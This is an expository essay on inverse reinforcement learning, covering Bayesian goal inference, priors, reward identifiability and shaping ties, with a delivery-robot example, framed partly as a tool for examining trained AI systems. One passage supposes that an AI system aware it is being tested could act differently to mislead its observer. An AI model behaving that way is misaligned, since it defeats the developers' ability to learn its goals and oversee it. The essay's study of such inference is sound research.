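# Inferring an AI System's Goals from Its Behaviour, and the Role of Priors

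## What does it mean to infer a goal from behaviour?

An observer cannot see an agent's goal, so they usually infer it from the agent's behaviour. For example, someone who walks to the kitchen with an empty mug probably wants a drink. In artificial intelligence, the formal version of this reasoning is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, and a program learns by trial and error to collect a high total. IRL starts with the behaviour and infers the reward function from it.

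The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. In his account, which *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) repeats, the observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and in various circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment.

### A robot at a fork

A delivery robot comes to a fork in an office corridor. The mail room is a short way down the left branch, and the charger is a short way down the right. A wrong turn means a detour. The robot turns left. Is it going to the mail room?

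The terms for discussing this come from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, here the robot's position and perhaps its battery level. An action is a move the robot can make, left or right. The reward function represents the goal, and for a robot with mail to deliver it might be 1 in the mail room and 0 everywhere else. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state, including states that never arise. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that actually happened.

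The observer at the fork has seen a trajectory of only one step. The robot's policy also covers what it would do there with a flat battery or with the left corridor blocked, and the observer can infer almost none of that from a single left turn.

A reward function alone predicts no behaviour. It must be combined with a planner, which is the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into a policy. If a robot is rewarded for reaching the mail room on its left but plans badly, it may well turn right. An observer who says "if it were going to the mail room, it would turn left" is therefore making an assumption about the robot's planner.

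### Bayes' rule applied to goals

Suppose the observer knows that this make of robot turns left with probability 0.9 if its goal is the mail room and 0.2 if its goal is the charger. Each number is a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed behaviour if a given goal were the true one. The two need not add up to 1, since each assumes a different goal. The left turn is evidence for the mail room over the charger by a factor of 4.5, the ratio of the two likelihoods. An observer who chooses the goal that makes the behaviour most probable, without stating a prior over goals, is using likelihood-only inference.

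But suppose the observer also has a log of the robot's past trips, and at this hour it has been on its way to the mail room three times in ten and to the charger the other seven. That gives a prior, the probability of each goal before the observer takes the behaviour into account: 0.3 and 0.7. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

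P(mail room | left) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

The result is the posterior, the probability of the goal given the behaviour. The mail room is still more likely than the charger, by about 1.9 to 1. With even priors, the odds would have been 4.5 to 1, a posterior of 0.82 for the mail room. With a prior for the mail room below about 0.18, the charger would have been more likely despite the left turn.

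Ramachandran and Amir applied the same rule to whole reward functions. For a reward function R and a set of observations O, the posterior P(R | O) is proportional to P(O | R) × P(R). They assume that the agent is trying to maximise its total reward rather than explore, and that its policy does not change with time or past events. Given R, the probabilities of separate choices then multiply. If the robot meets a second fork with the same likelihoods and turns towards the mail room again, the ratio becomes 4.5 × 4.5, or 20.25, and the posterior rises to about 0.90. Ramachandran and Amir chose to output a probability distribution over reward functions because a typical IRL problem holds too little information to single out one, and several quite different rewards can fit the same behaviour.

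### Where the likelihoods come from

The figures 0.9 and 0.2 were stipulated above. In practice the observer has to derive them from each candidate reward function, and the standard tool is a noisy-choice model known as Boltzmann rationality, or softmax. It needs the value of each action, written Q(s, a). This is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The probability of an action rises with the exponential of its value:

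P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / [sum of exp(α Q(s, b)) over all available actions b]

The number α is the rationality parameter, which Ramachandran and Amir describe as the degree of confidence in the agent's ability to choose high-value actions. At α = 0 the agent picks at random. As α grows, the agent comes to take the best action almost every time, and mistakes that lose a lot of value become rare much faster than mistakes that lose little.

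With two actions, only the gap between their values matters. Say that for a robot bound for the mail room, left is worth 2.2 more than right, and for a robot bound for the charger, right is worth 1.39 more than left. At α = 1 these gaps give back the 0.9 and 0.2. Other values of α give other answers, with the same left turn and the same prior of 0.3:

| α | P(left) if mail room | P(left) if charger | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for mail room |
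|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 2.25 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 16.8 | 0.88 |

A random agent's behaviour carries no information about its goal, so in the top row the posterior equals the prior. At α = 0.5 the charger is very slightly the more probable goal. So even in this small case, the conclusion depends on how good the observer thinks the robot is at choosing, and the problem is harder for an observer who knows neither the goal nor α.

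*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, compares two interpretations of the noise. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the noise is error: the agent sometimes fails to pick the best action. Economists usually assume that the agent always picks the best action, but based on something the observer cannot see. A robot on its way to the charger might turn left because it planned badly, or because its camera picked up a wet floor on the right. Both interpretations lead to a softmax formula, with somewhat different ways of computing the values that go into it. The economists' parameter σ is the inverse of α, so a σ near zero means near-perfect choice. The difference between the interpretations matters to anyone who wants to act on the inference, since it makes sense to correct an agent's errors but much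 less sense to overrule it when it has information the observer lacks.

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites several experiments in which softmax worked well as a model of human behaviour, both for learning from people's demonstrations and for predicting their actions. These results are decent support for using softmax to model people, but much weaker support for using it to model a trained neural network, whose mistakes may follow a different pattern.

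### From learning human values to examining machines

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They intended them both for finding out what reward function a natural system such as an animal is optimising and for apprenticeship, where a machine learns a skill by watching an expert. Inferring what the expert prefers can help a machine in situations where it has no expert actions to copy. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. If it only copies an expert driver's turns, it can fail at the first intersection the expert never visited, but if it works out that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan its own route. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe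 to be the largest published application, in which Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

AI safety researchers took up IRL for a related reason: people are bad at writing down what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recall the textbook case of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Perhaps a machine could instead learn the right objective by watching people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in the simple version of this idea. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot might infer from someone's morning behaviour that they want coffee and adopt the goal of having coffee itself, when it should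 aim for the person to have it. The second flaw is deeper. IRL assumes that the person acts efficiently, as though nobody were watching, but watching someone make coffee efficiently may not teach a robot well how to make it. They prove that when the person and robot share the person's reward, acting optimally in isolation is generally not the person's best policy, because the person can sometimes do better by giving up some reward to show the robot more.

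The most far-reaching version of the plan is ambitious value learning. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines this as an AI system learning from human behaviour an explicit utility function (roughly, a reward function) that captures what humans care about, then maximising it more capably than humans can. The essay assumes unlimited computing power and data. The observer may even invent a world, place a person in it with a made-up past, and record how they act.

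For a person, this is only a thought experiment. When the observer is a human and the agent is an AI system, much of it becomes ordinary engineering. A developer can rerun the system from the same starting point, with no memory of the previous run, or make a thousand copies and change one thing for each, such as the battery level of the robot at the fork. Russell's list also included the agent's sensory inputs, which a developer can log but which are mostly out of reach for a human subject. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on programs. They generated random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, set two kinds of simulated agent to work on them, and recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. They could check the answers because they had chosen the rewards themselves. Nobody can check answers this way for a system whose goals, if it has any, came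 from training.

However, reruns add evidence only if the noise varies independently between runs. A fully deterministic robot that turned left on the first run will turn left on the hundredth if it starts in an identical state, so an observer who multiplies 4.5 by itself a hundred times is counting the same evidence repeatedly. Different situations are more informative than repeats, particularly when the candidate goals call for different actions in them. At the fork, the observer might swap the mail room and the charger and run the robot again. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates the choice of situation. At each step, its method picks the starting state for the next demonstration that should most reduce the uncertainty in the posterior, or most improve the policy learned from it.

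Tests also change the behaviour they measure if the agent can recognise them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a person can have good reason to act differently in front of a learner. An AI system that models its observer could do the same, to inform or to mislead, and the standard likelihood does not account for this.

A developer also knows at least part of how the system was trained, and this knowledge mainly affects the prior. If the developers rewarded the robot for deliveries, that is a reason to give the mail room a prior above 0.3. It isn't conclusive, because if the charger had stood next to the mail room throughout training, a robot that always went to the charger could have scored nearly as well.

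### The dispute over the prior

Whether an observer needs a prior is disputed. Many working methods state none. Gammelli and colleagues, for example, present a standard technique that fits the reward function by choosing the parameters that make the expert's trajectories most probable. Omitting the prior is attractive because priors over goals are hard to justify, and an observer who begins by expecting a sinister goal is more likely to report one. Enough evidence can also outweigh a bad prior. If the mail room starts with a prior of 1 per cent, four left turns at four separate forks like the first will still raise its probability to about 0.81.

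Methods that don't state a prior can still imply one. Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the agent's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's method returns the same answer as Bayesian inference with a Laplacian prior, under which rewards are probably close to zero in most states. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2011) extend the point to five earlier algorithms, four of which match a uniform prior and one a Gaussian. However, their proof counts whatever measure of fit each algorithm used as a "likelihood", so it shows less than it might seem to about what those methods assume.

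A defender of likelihood-only inference can also accept the result and say that a uniform prior is as good as none. This is true for identifying the best-supported goal, but not for estimating how probable that goal is. At the fork, a uniform prior gives a probability of 0.82, while the robot's own log supports 0.66.

More forks would close that gap, as long as the two goals keep predicting different turns. If they predict the same turns with the same probabilities, the likelihood ratio is 1 at every fork, and the posterior is still 0.3 to 0.7 after a thousand forks.

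## How much can likelihood alone say about a goal?

Likelihood alone cannot separate goals that predict exactly the same behaviour, so how much an observer can learn from it depends on how often different goals do this. To give the observer a fair chance, we assume for now that they know the robot's planner and can watch everything it does for as long as they like. They can then count how often the robot takes each action in each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that these frequencies converge on the robot's true policy as long as it keeps returning to every state. The observer then knows the whole policy without sampling error and lacks only the reward function.

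### Reward functions that tie

The simplest candidate is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal because no action is better than any other. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that the zero reward is therefore a possible answer to every IRL problem. More generally, many reward functions make the same policy optimal. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy and treat it as a key issue for all three methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

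A reward can make a behaviour optimal without making it probable. A perfect planner that is indifferent between the branches might toss a coin, which would give ten left turns in a row a probability of 1 in 1,024. The zero reward ties with "go to the mail room" only if the planner always turns left when indifferent. Under the softmax planner, a zero reward predicts left turns half the time, so a robot that turns left nine times in ten rules it out. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, complain that this stock example has misled people into thinking rewards are never identifiable. They are right about the example for softmax-like planners, but other ties between rewards are harder to remove.

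Doubling every reward doesn't change what a perfect planner does, because the best action stays the same. For a softmax planner, it has the same effect as doubling α, and at the fork it raises the rate of left turns from 0.90 to 0.99. An observer can therefore recover the scale of the rewards, but only if they know α.

Adding the same constant to every reward does not change either planner's behaviour, provided the task never ends or always lasts the same number of steps. But it can change how an observer would describe the goal. If the fork is a single choice that ends the trip, and α = 1, a robot that turns left 90 per cent of the time values the mail room 2.2 more than the charger. The mail room may be worth 2.2 to it and the charger 0, or the mail room may be worth 0 and the charger −2.2, in which case the robot is simply avoiding the charger. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) give a general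 version of this example in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, where an agent that moves from A to B may like B or may dislike A.

A larger family of ties comes from potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential. Then change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a:

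R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The robot gains γΦ(s′) when it enters s′ and loses Φ(s′) when it leaves. The loss comes one step later, so it is multiplied by γ and cancels the gain. Over a whole path, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which does not depend on what the robot does.

In a three-state example, the robot moves between a fork in a corridor, a mail room and a charger. At the fork it can wait or go to either of the other two states, and from those it can only return to the fork. The example uses γ = 0.9 and a potential of 10 at the charger and 0 at the other two states.

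| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fork to mail room | 1 | 1 |
| Mail room to fork | 0 | 0 |
| Fork to charger | 0 | 9 |
| Charger to fork | 0 | −10 |
| Wait at fork | 0 | 0 |

A round trip to the charger is still worth 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0, and a round trip to the mail room is still worth 1. The gaps between the values of the available actions are the same under both rewards, so each planner chooses left with the same probability as before. Yet anyone who saw only the last column would probably guess that this robot's goal is to reach the charger.

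### What the theorems establish

Cao and colleagues work out every reward function that fits a given policy. Their agent is entropy-regularised, which means that on top of its reward it earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. Its best policy is again a softmax, with the weight on the bonus, λ, playing the part of 1/α. If the observed policy is π, the rewards that produce it are exactly those of the form

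R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × [average of v(s′) over the states s′ that a can lead to]

where v can be any function that gives each state a number. For each choice of v there is exactly one such reward function, and v(s) is then the total value the agent can expect from state s. Counting gives the same answer. With three states and three actions in each, a reward function has nine numbers. The policy fixes only six, because the probabilities in each state have to add up to 1, and the other three are free. The underlying trouble is that an agent's choices depend on the sum of what an action pays now and what it makes possible later, and the policy does not show how the sum divides.

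Their next theorem covers an observer who sees two agents with the same reward but different discount factors, or in environments that respond differently to the same actions. If the difference is large enough, only one reward function fits both policies, up to an added constant. In the corridor, changing the discount factor is enough. At γ = 0.5, the shaped reward makes a trip to the charger worth 9 + 0.5 × (−10) = 4, more than the mail room is worth, so a robot with that reward would now turn right. Runs at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 together rule out every alternative except rewards that differ by a constant.

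Swapping the two rooms reveals less about the reward. Cao and colleagues attach rewards to a state and an action, so the 9 stays with turning right when the rooms change places, and the swap exposes it. But a reward that adds 9 for leaving the fork in either direction and subtracts 10 for returning from either room fits the robot's behaviour in both layouts. This is why the theorem requires the environments to be sufficiently different. Cao and colleagues warn that even then, the equations that separate the rewards can be close to degenerate, so that small errors in the estimated policy become large errors in the reward.

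The theorem is also weaker if a reward can depend on where the agent ends up, so that the 9 moves with the charger when someone moves it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) allows such rewards and cites the 1999 result that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. No rearrangement of the corridor can then break a shaping tie while γ stays the same. This also makes the tie fairly harmless, since the two rewards have the same best policies in any corridor anyone could build. Only a change of discount factor can separate them. This is a problem for an observer of a trained AI system because, although a developer can easily move the rooms, a finished network usually has no setting for its discount factor.

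Skalse and colleagues also describe ties that come from uncertain outcomes. If a turn leads to one of two places by chance, only the average reward affects the robot's choice, so raising one outcome's reward and lowering the other's to compensate leaves its behaviour unchanged. Rewards for impossible moves can also take any value without affecting behaviour. They also prove that anything computed from an ambiguous object is at least as ambiguous, so an observer who has only the robot's trajectories cannot identify its reward more precisely than one who has its policy.

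Kim and colleagues ask whether an observer can recover the rewards for whole paths even if the rewards for single steps stay hidden. They prove that this is always possible, up to a constant, for an entropy-regularised agent with one starting point in a deterministic world. This is because the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If the robot takes one route nine times as often as another, that route's total reward is higher by log 9, or about 2.2. Recovering the rewards for single steps also requires enough variety among the paths. If every path that goes through the lobby also goes through the mail room, the observer can't tell which of the two rooms the reward comes from.

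Even the result for paths can fail when actions have random outcomes. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, every action sends the agent to a random state. One state gives 10 more reward than the rest, but the agent can't reach it more often by choosing different actions, so its policy is the same as under a constant reward.

### Methods that state no prior

In practice, the usual methods return a single reward function. Ng and Russell's rule chooses the reward that makes the observed policy beat the next-best alternative by the largest margin, with a limit on the size of each reward and a penalty on their total size. Maximizing the margin alone would rule out the zero reward, whose margin is zero. At the one-choice fork, suppose rewards range from −1 to 1 and the penalty is a multiple of the sum of their absolute values. If the multiple is below 1, the rule returns 1 for the mail room and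 −1 for the charger, so a robot that merely likes mail is described as disliking the charger just as strongly. If the multiple is above 1, the rule returns zeros. The robot's behaviour supports neither answer over the obvious one of 1 for the mail room and 0 for the charger.

Maximum-likelihood IRL chooses the reward that makes the observed actions most probable. *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014) reports that it quickly finds the unknown reward from optimal or near-optimal behaviour, assuming the reward is a weighted sum of features the observer already knows. At the fork, nine left turns in ten give a reward gap of 2.2. Ten out of ten give no finite answer, because a larger gap always makes the data slightly more probable. Even when the gap is finite, the likelihood is the same however the gap is divided between the two rooms. A program that starts with both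 rewards at zero and adjusts them step by step to increase the likelihood will end at 1.1 and −1.1, since every step moves the two rewards by equal and opposite amounts. If it starts from 5 and 5, it ends at 6.1 and 3.9, so the starting point determines which pair of rewards it chooses, as a prior would have done.

The most influential method of this kind is maximum-entropy IRL, from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each path by its feature counts, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Many probability distributions over paths have the same average counts as the demonstrations, and Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that adds no further preference between paths. In a world without chance it has the form

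P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z

where f is the list of the path's feature counts, θ is the list of reward weights, and Z is the sum of the exponentials over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Fitting θ this way turns out to be the same as maximum likelihood with this formula. The entropy principle therefore chooses a distribution over behaviour. It does not choose among reward functions that give rise to the same distribution, and those tie as before.

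This path-level formula differs from the softmax of Ramachandran and Amir, which spreads probability over the actions available at each step. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first step. Under the path-level formula, each path has a probability of one third. Under the action-level formula, the agent first chooses between two equally good steps, so the path with its own first step has a probability of one half and the other two have one quarter each. Seeing the agent take the path with its own first step is therefore 1.5 times as strong evidence for the goal B under the action-level formula. The action-level probabilities can also change when the agent travels from B back to A, although the paths are the same.

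Ziebart and colleagues compared the path-level and action-level models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. On unseen trips, the path-level model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8 per cent of the distance, against 77.3 per cent for the action-level model and 72.4 per cent for a model that picked the fastest route. The improvement is statistically significant but small, and predicting where taxis go is easier than finding out what their drivers want. Still, even likelihood-only inference requires choosing a planner, and reasonable people have made different choices.

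### The priors inside these methods

Ramachandran and Amir use an explicit prior to choose among rewards that fit the behaviour equally well. At the one-choice fork, a prior that favours rewards near zero will favour dividing the reward gap between the two rooms. A prior that rules out negative rewards will exclude the possibility that the robot is avoiding the charger.

Choi and Kim show how the other methods fit into this scheme. Most of them maximise a measure of fit to the behaviour, sometimes minus a penalty on the reward function. The log posterior is the log likelihood plus the log prior, up to a constant, so the penalty corresponds to the negative of the log prior. A penalty on the squares of the rewards corresponds to a Gaussian prior, a penalty on their absolute values to a Laplacian prior, and no penalty to a uniform prior. Ng and Russell's work appears under two different priors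 because it includes two methods. Ramachandran and Amir's Laplacian result concerns the method for a fully known policy, while Choi and Kim's uniform prior applies to the method for sampled trajectories.

Choi and Kim list maximum-entropy IRL as having a uniform prior, but Ziebart and colleagues acknowledge that feature counts from a finite sample are uncertain. Allowing for this uncertainty adds a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which makes the answer a posterior maximum. The optimisation procedure in their experiments has a similar effect by itself.

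Changing the prior can greatly change the inferred reward while hardly changing the behaviour that follows from it. Choi and Kim ran the same likelihood with two priors on small grid worlds, using ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. They drew the true reward weights from a Gaussian distribution and used that same Gaussian as one of the priors, which gave it an unfair advantage over the other, a uniform prior. In a grid with 36 weights, the estimates were on average 0.83 away from the true weights with the Gaussian prior and 4.45 away with the uniform one. (A guess of zero for every weight would have been about 1.9 away.) Yet the policies planned from the two estimates were almost equally good, with losses of 0.16 and 0.13. With 576 weights, the uniform prior also led to worse behaviour, with a loss of 1.06 against 0.40 for the Gaussian.

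An observer who has a posterior must still decide how to summarise it. Ramachandran and Amir report its average. Choi and Kim object that the average includes many rewards that don't fit the behaviour. They give an example with five states in a row, where the agent's best action is always to try to move right. Even with the prior centred on the true reward, optimising the posterior's average reward leads to the wrong action in the leftmost state. Optimising the most probable reward leads to the correct action in every state, so they prefer to report that reward.

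### Why a flat prior is not neutral

The most probable reward has its own weakness, since it depends on the units used. At the one-choice fork, one observer might describe the robot by the reward gap between the rooms, and another by its probability of turning left. These descriptions are equivalent, with a gap of 2.2 corresponding to a probability of 0.9. But before seeing any choices, an observer with a flat prior over gaps from −5 to 5 assigns a 28 per cent chance that the robot turns left at least 90 per cent of the time. An observer with a flat prior over probabilities assigns a 10 per cent chance. After nine left turns in ten, the first observer's most probable gap is 2.2, while the second's is 1.6 after converting their posterior into gaps.

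Maximum likelihood has the advantage of avoiding this problem, since its estimates of 2.2 and 0.9 are the same answer in different units. It avoids the problem because it doesn't assign probabilities to ranges of goals. An observer who needs to know the chance that a robot has a dangerous goal will still have to choose the units in which the prior is flat.

The choice of features used to distinguish goals causes a similar problem. With equal priors on the mail room and the charger, the mail room had a probability of 0.82 after one left turn. If the observer lists "go to the charger to recharge" and "go to the charger to park" as separate goals and gives all three goals equal priors, that probability drops to 0.69, even though nothing about the robot has changed.

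A prior that is flat over rewards still favours some behaviours over others. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove this in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* for the uniform prior that Ramachandran and Amir suggested, in which every reward is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. For example, suppose a robot can turn left towards two rooms or right towards one, and it goes to whichever room has the highest reward. If the observer has the same flat prior for each room's reward, each room is equally likely to be the best, so before seeing the robot move, the observer gives a probability of two thirds to it turning left.

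Lazzati and Metelli construct a replacement prior that gives every policy of interest the same weight. It limits the values that rewards lead to, rather than limiting the rewards themselves as the original does. But the construction depends on the environment, and they show that a prior that weights these policies equally in one environment may not do so in another.

A limited list of goals is a much stronger prior than any of these, because it gives a probability of exactly zero to everything left out. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no evidence can raise that probability. Suppose the robot is heading for a printer just past the mail room, but the observer's list contains only the mail room and the charger. Every left turn will then make the observer more confident of the wrong goal. Vroman's known features and the 22 road characteristics in the taxi study impose the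 same kind of limit. If a driver avoids a street because an old rival lives there, the taxi model cannot represent that driver's reward function. Lists are still useful, because without one the observer would have to consider every shaped version of every goal. But an observer who compares only the likelihoods of the goals on a list is using a prior.

### When more data help

If two rewards predict different behaviour, enough independent observations will overwhelm any nonzero prior. At forks like the original one, each observation of a true mail-room robot multiplies the odds that it is one by about 3.1 on average. Even from a prior of one in a million, about twelve forks bring the odds to roughly even. If the observer has time to collect more observations, it isn't worth arguing about the priors on goals like these.

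If two rewards make the observed behaviour equally likely, observing it doesn't change the odds between them. An observer who starts out thinking the shaped reward in the table is a million times less likely than the original will still think so after any number of trips. Another who starts with even odds will keep them, and neither can use the data to show that the other is wrong.

Someone who distrusts priors can report the whole set of tied goals. This is reasonable, and much recent work uses this approach. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, describe how the field has turned to estimating the feasible set, which contains all the rewards compatible with the demonstrations, and postponing the choice of one. Likelihood alone cannot narrow the set further. Whether the set is enough depends on what the observer wants to do next.

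### When a tie matters

Skalse and colleagues define data as good enough for a purpose if any two reward functions that would produce the same data would also produce the same result for that purpose. If the purpose is to have a second robot deliver mail in the same corridor, we don't need to know whether the original or the shaped reward is the real one, because both have the same best policy.

In the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) distinguishes imitation, where the inferred preferences need only be useful, from the study of an agent's motivations, where they need to be true. Skalse doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Cao and colleagues cite a related worry among economists that a rule describing how people behave under one government policy may fail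 when the policy changes, because the rule was a product of people's incentives under the old one.

The one-choice fork shows how this happens. The robot that likes the mail room (2.2 for the mail room, 0 for the charger) and the robot that dislikes the charger (0 and −2.2) behave identically there. Suppose a third branch opens to an empty cupboard, worth 0 to both. With α = 1, the robot that likes the mail room goes there 82 per cent of the time, while the one that dislikes the charger goes to the mail room and the cupboard 47 per cent of the time each. A few trips would now be enough to tell them apart, but an observer who had to predict the robot's behaviour before the cupboard opened could have relied only on a prior. Rewards for impossible moves carry the same risk. Until someone adds a door from the charger to the mail room, no behaviour can reveal what the robot would gain by going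 straight from one to the other.

For an AI system, the ties in likelihood to worry about are between rewards that lead to the same behaviour in every situation the developers can test but different behaviour in one that comes up later. More varied tests will reduce the number of these ties, but they can't eliminate them all unless they cover every situation that matters.

### Choosing within a tied set

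An observer who must act in a new environment has to choose among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour equally well. Lazzati and Metelli sort existing approaches by how they handle risk. Some methods take any reward that fits. Others choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across those rewards, which can be very cautious and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli take the average, or centroid, of a bounded subset of the rewards, using a prior that treats all policies alike.

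The averages have simple formulas. For a perfect planner with a deterministic policy, the centroid assigns a reward of 1 to each action the expert took in the states it visited, and 0 to the other actions in those states. For an entropy-regularised agent, the centroid is log π(a | s). Apart from scale, this is Cao and colleagues' formula with v set to zero everywhere. In the original environment, planning with the centroid gives a policy that is optimal under the true reward, provided the observer models the planner correctly. In a new environment, the resulting policy tends to repeat the expert's actions. When Lazzati and Metelli tried this on a ten-by-ten grid with the effect of every movement reversed, the policies repeated the demonstrated actions as far as they could.

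If the mail room and charger in the corridor changed places, a robot with the centroid reward would likewise keep turning left, into the charger. When the prior favours no policy over another, averaging over the tied rewards only restates the behaviour as a reward for behaving that way. Lazzati and Metelli offer the centroid as a compromise for someone who has no other information, and do not claim that the expert's reward really comes from their prior.

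Shehab and colleagues make stronger assumptions and recover more about the reward. They study rewards that can change over time, which makes the tied set much larger, because v can be chosen freely at every moment. Their first assumption is that the reward seldom changes, so they choose the member of the tied set with the fewest switches, and they give an algorithm that finds it exactly. In a five-by-five grid world with five true switches, the algorithm found all five when given the agent's exact policy. When given sampled trajectories instead, it found all five from 8 million, but an average of only 3.5 from 1 million and 1.1 from 200,000. When data are scarce, the preference for few switches leads the algorithm to find few, however many there really are.

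Shehab and colleagues also assume that the reward at every moment is a mixture of a small number of features, which the observer need not know in advance. They learned a reward in an open grid and used it to plan in a grid with barriers. They then measured how well the resulting policy predicted the behaviour of an agent with the true reward. The average log probability was −1.252, compared with −1.250 for the true reward and −1.324 for maximum-entropy IRL. The comparison slightly favours their method, because maximum-entropy IRL had to fit a single unchanging reward to an agent whose reward kept changing. More importantly, they built the true reward from two features, a home and a source of water, so their prior was correct by construction. The experiment doesn't show whether it would be correct for an agent whose goals came out of training.

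## What happens when part of the path is hidden?

So far the observer has seen every step the robot took and has known the building as well as the robot does. Real observers often lack one or the other. They may see only part of a route, such as a single frame from a security camera. Or they may see the whole route but misjudge the robot's alternatives because they don't know that a door is locked or that the robot has an old map. Both problems can lead to a confident wrong answer about the goal, but they need different solutions.

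### Summing over unseen routes

Suppose a camera photographs the robot once, at a place x, partway through a trip. To work out how probable the photograph is if the robot has goal g, the observer has to allow for every trip the robot might have been making. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, give the formula. With s for a starting point and r for a route from s to the goal, it is

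P(x | g) = sum over all s and r of P(x | r) × P(r | s, g) × P(s)

P(s) is the probability that the trip started at s. P(r | s, g) is the probability that a robot with goal g takes route r from s. This depends on the robot's planner, for which Chandra and colleagues use the step-by-step softmax. P(x | r) is the probability that the photograph shows x if the robot takes route r. Chandra and colleagues assume the camera is equally likely to go off at any point on the route, so each place on a long route has a small chance of appearing in the photograph.

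The goal alone does not determine any of these three probabilities. We can know that a robot's goal is to go to the mail room without knowing where robots start, how this one chooses between equally short routes, or when the camera takes pictures. The likelihood cannot be calculated until someone supplies those distributions. So an observer who works from a partial sighting and claims to use only the likelihood is already using a prior over the processes that generate behaviour, even if they have no prior over goals.

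The observer could try to avoid this by scoring each goal by the route that best fits the photograph. But this favours goals that the robot can reach in many ways, because the more routes a goal has, the more likely it is that one of them passes the camera.

Chandra and colleagues also assume that the starting point is independent of the goal. This assumption simplifies the sum but is often false. For example, a robot that has just left the charger is probably not heading back to it.

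### The robot at the junction

Suppose every trip lasts four steps, and the camera takes one photograph at a random step. It shows the robot at a junction. The observer is considering three goals:

- **Mail room.** The only route passes the junction for one step, so the likelihood is 1/4.
- **Charger.** There are three equally good routes, and one of them passes the junction for one step. The likelihood is 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12.
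- **Standing at the junction.** The robot arrives at step two and stays there, so the likelihood is 3/4.

If we went by likelihood alone, we would choose the third goal, which has three times the likelihood of the mail room and nine times that of the charger. But hardly anyone would build a robot to stand at a junction. The goal has a high likelihood because it is tailored to the photograph, and an observer could invent a similar goal for any photograph.

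With priors of 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01 for the three goals, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.075, 0.0575 and 0.0075. These rescale to posteriors of about 0.54, 0.41 and 0.05, so the mail room is now the most probable goal, though not by much. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Mail room | Charger | Standing at junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors 0.30, 0.69, 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
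| Equal priors | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Priors 0.20, 0.79, 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Priors 0.27, 0.63, 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Original priors, but a charger robot always goes through the junction | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.03 |

If the priors for the mail room and charger keep their original ratio, standing at the junction needs a prior of about 9 per cent to be the best explanation. Observers can give it quite different priors below that and still agree that it isn't the best explanation. The choice between the mail room and the charger is much more sensitive to the priors. The charger becomes the better explanation once its prior is more than three times the mail room's, and it was 2.3 times based on the robot's log.

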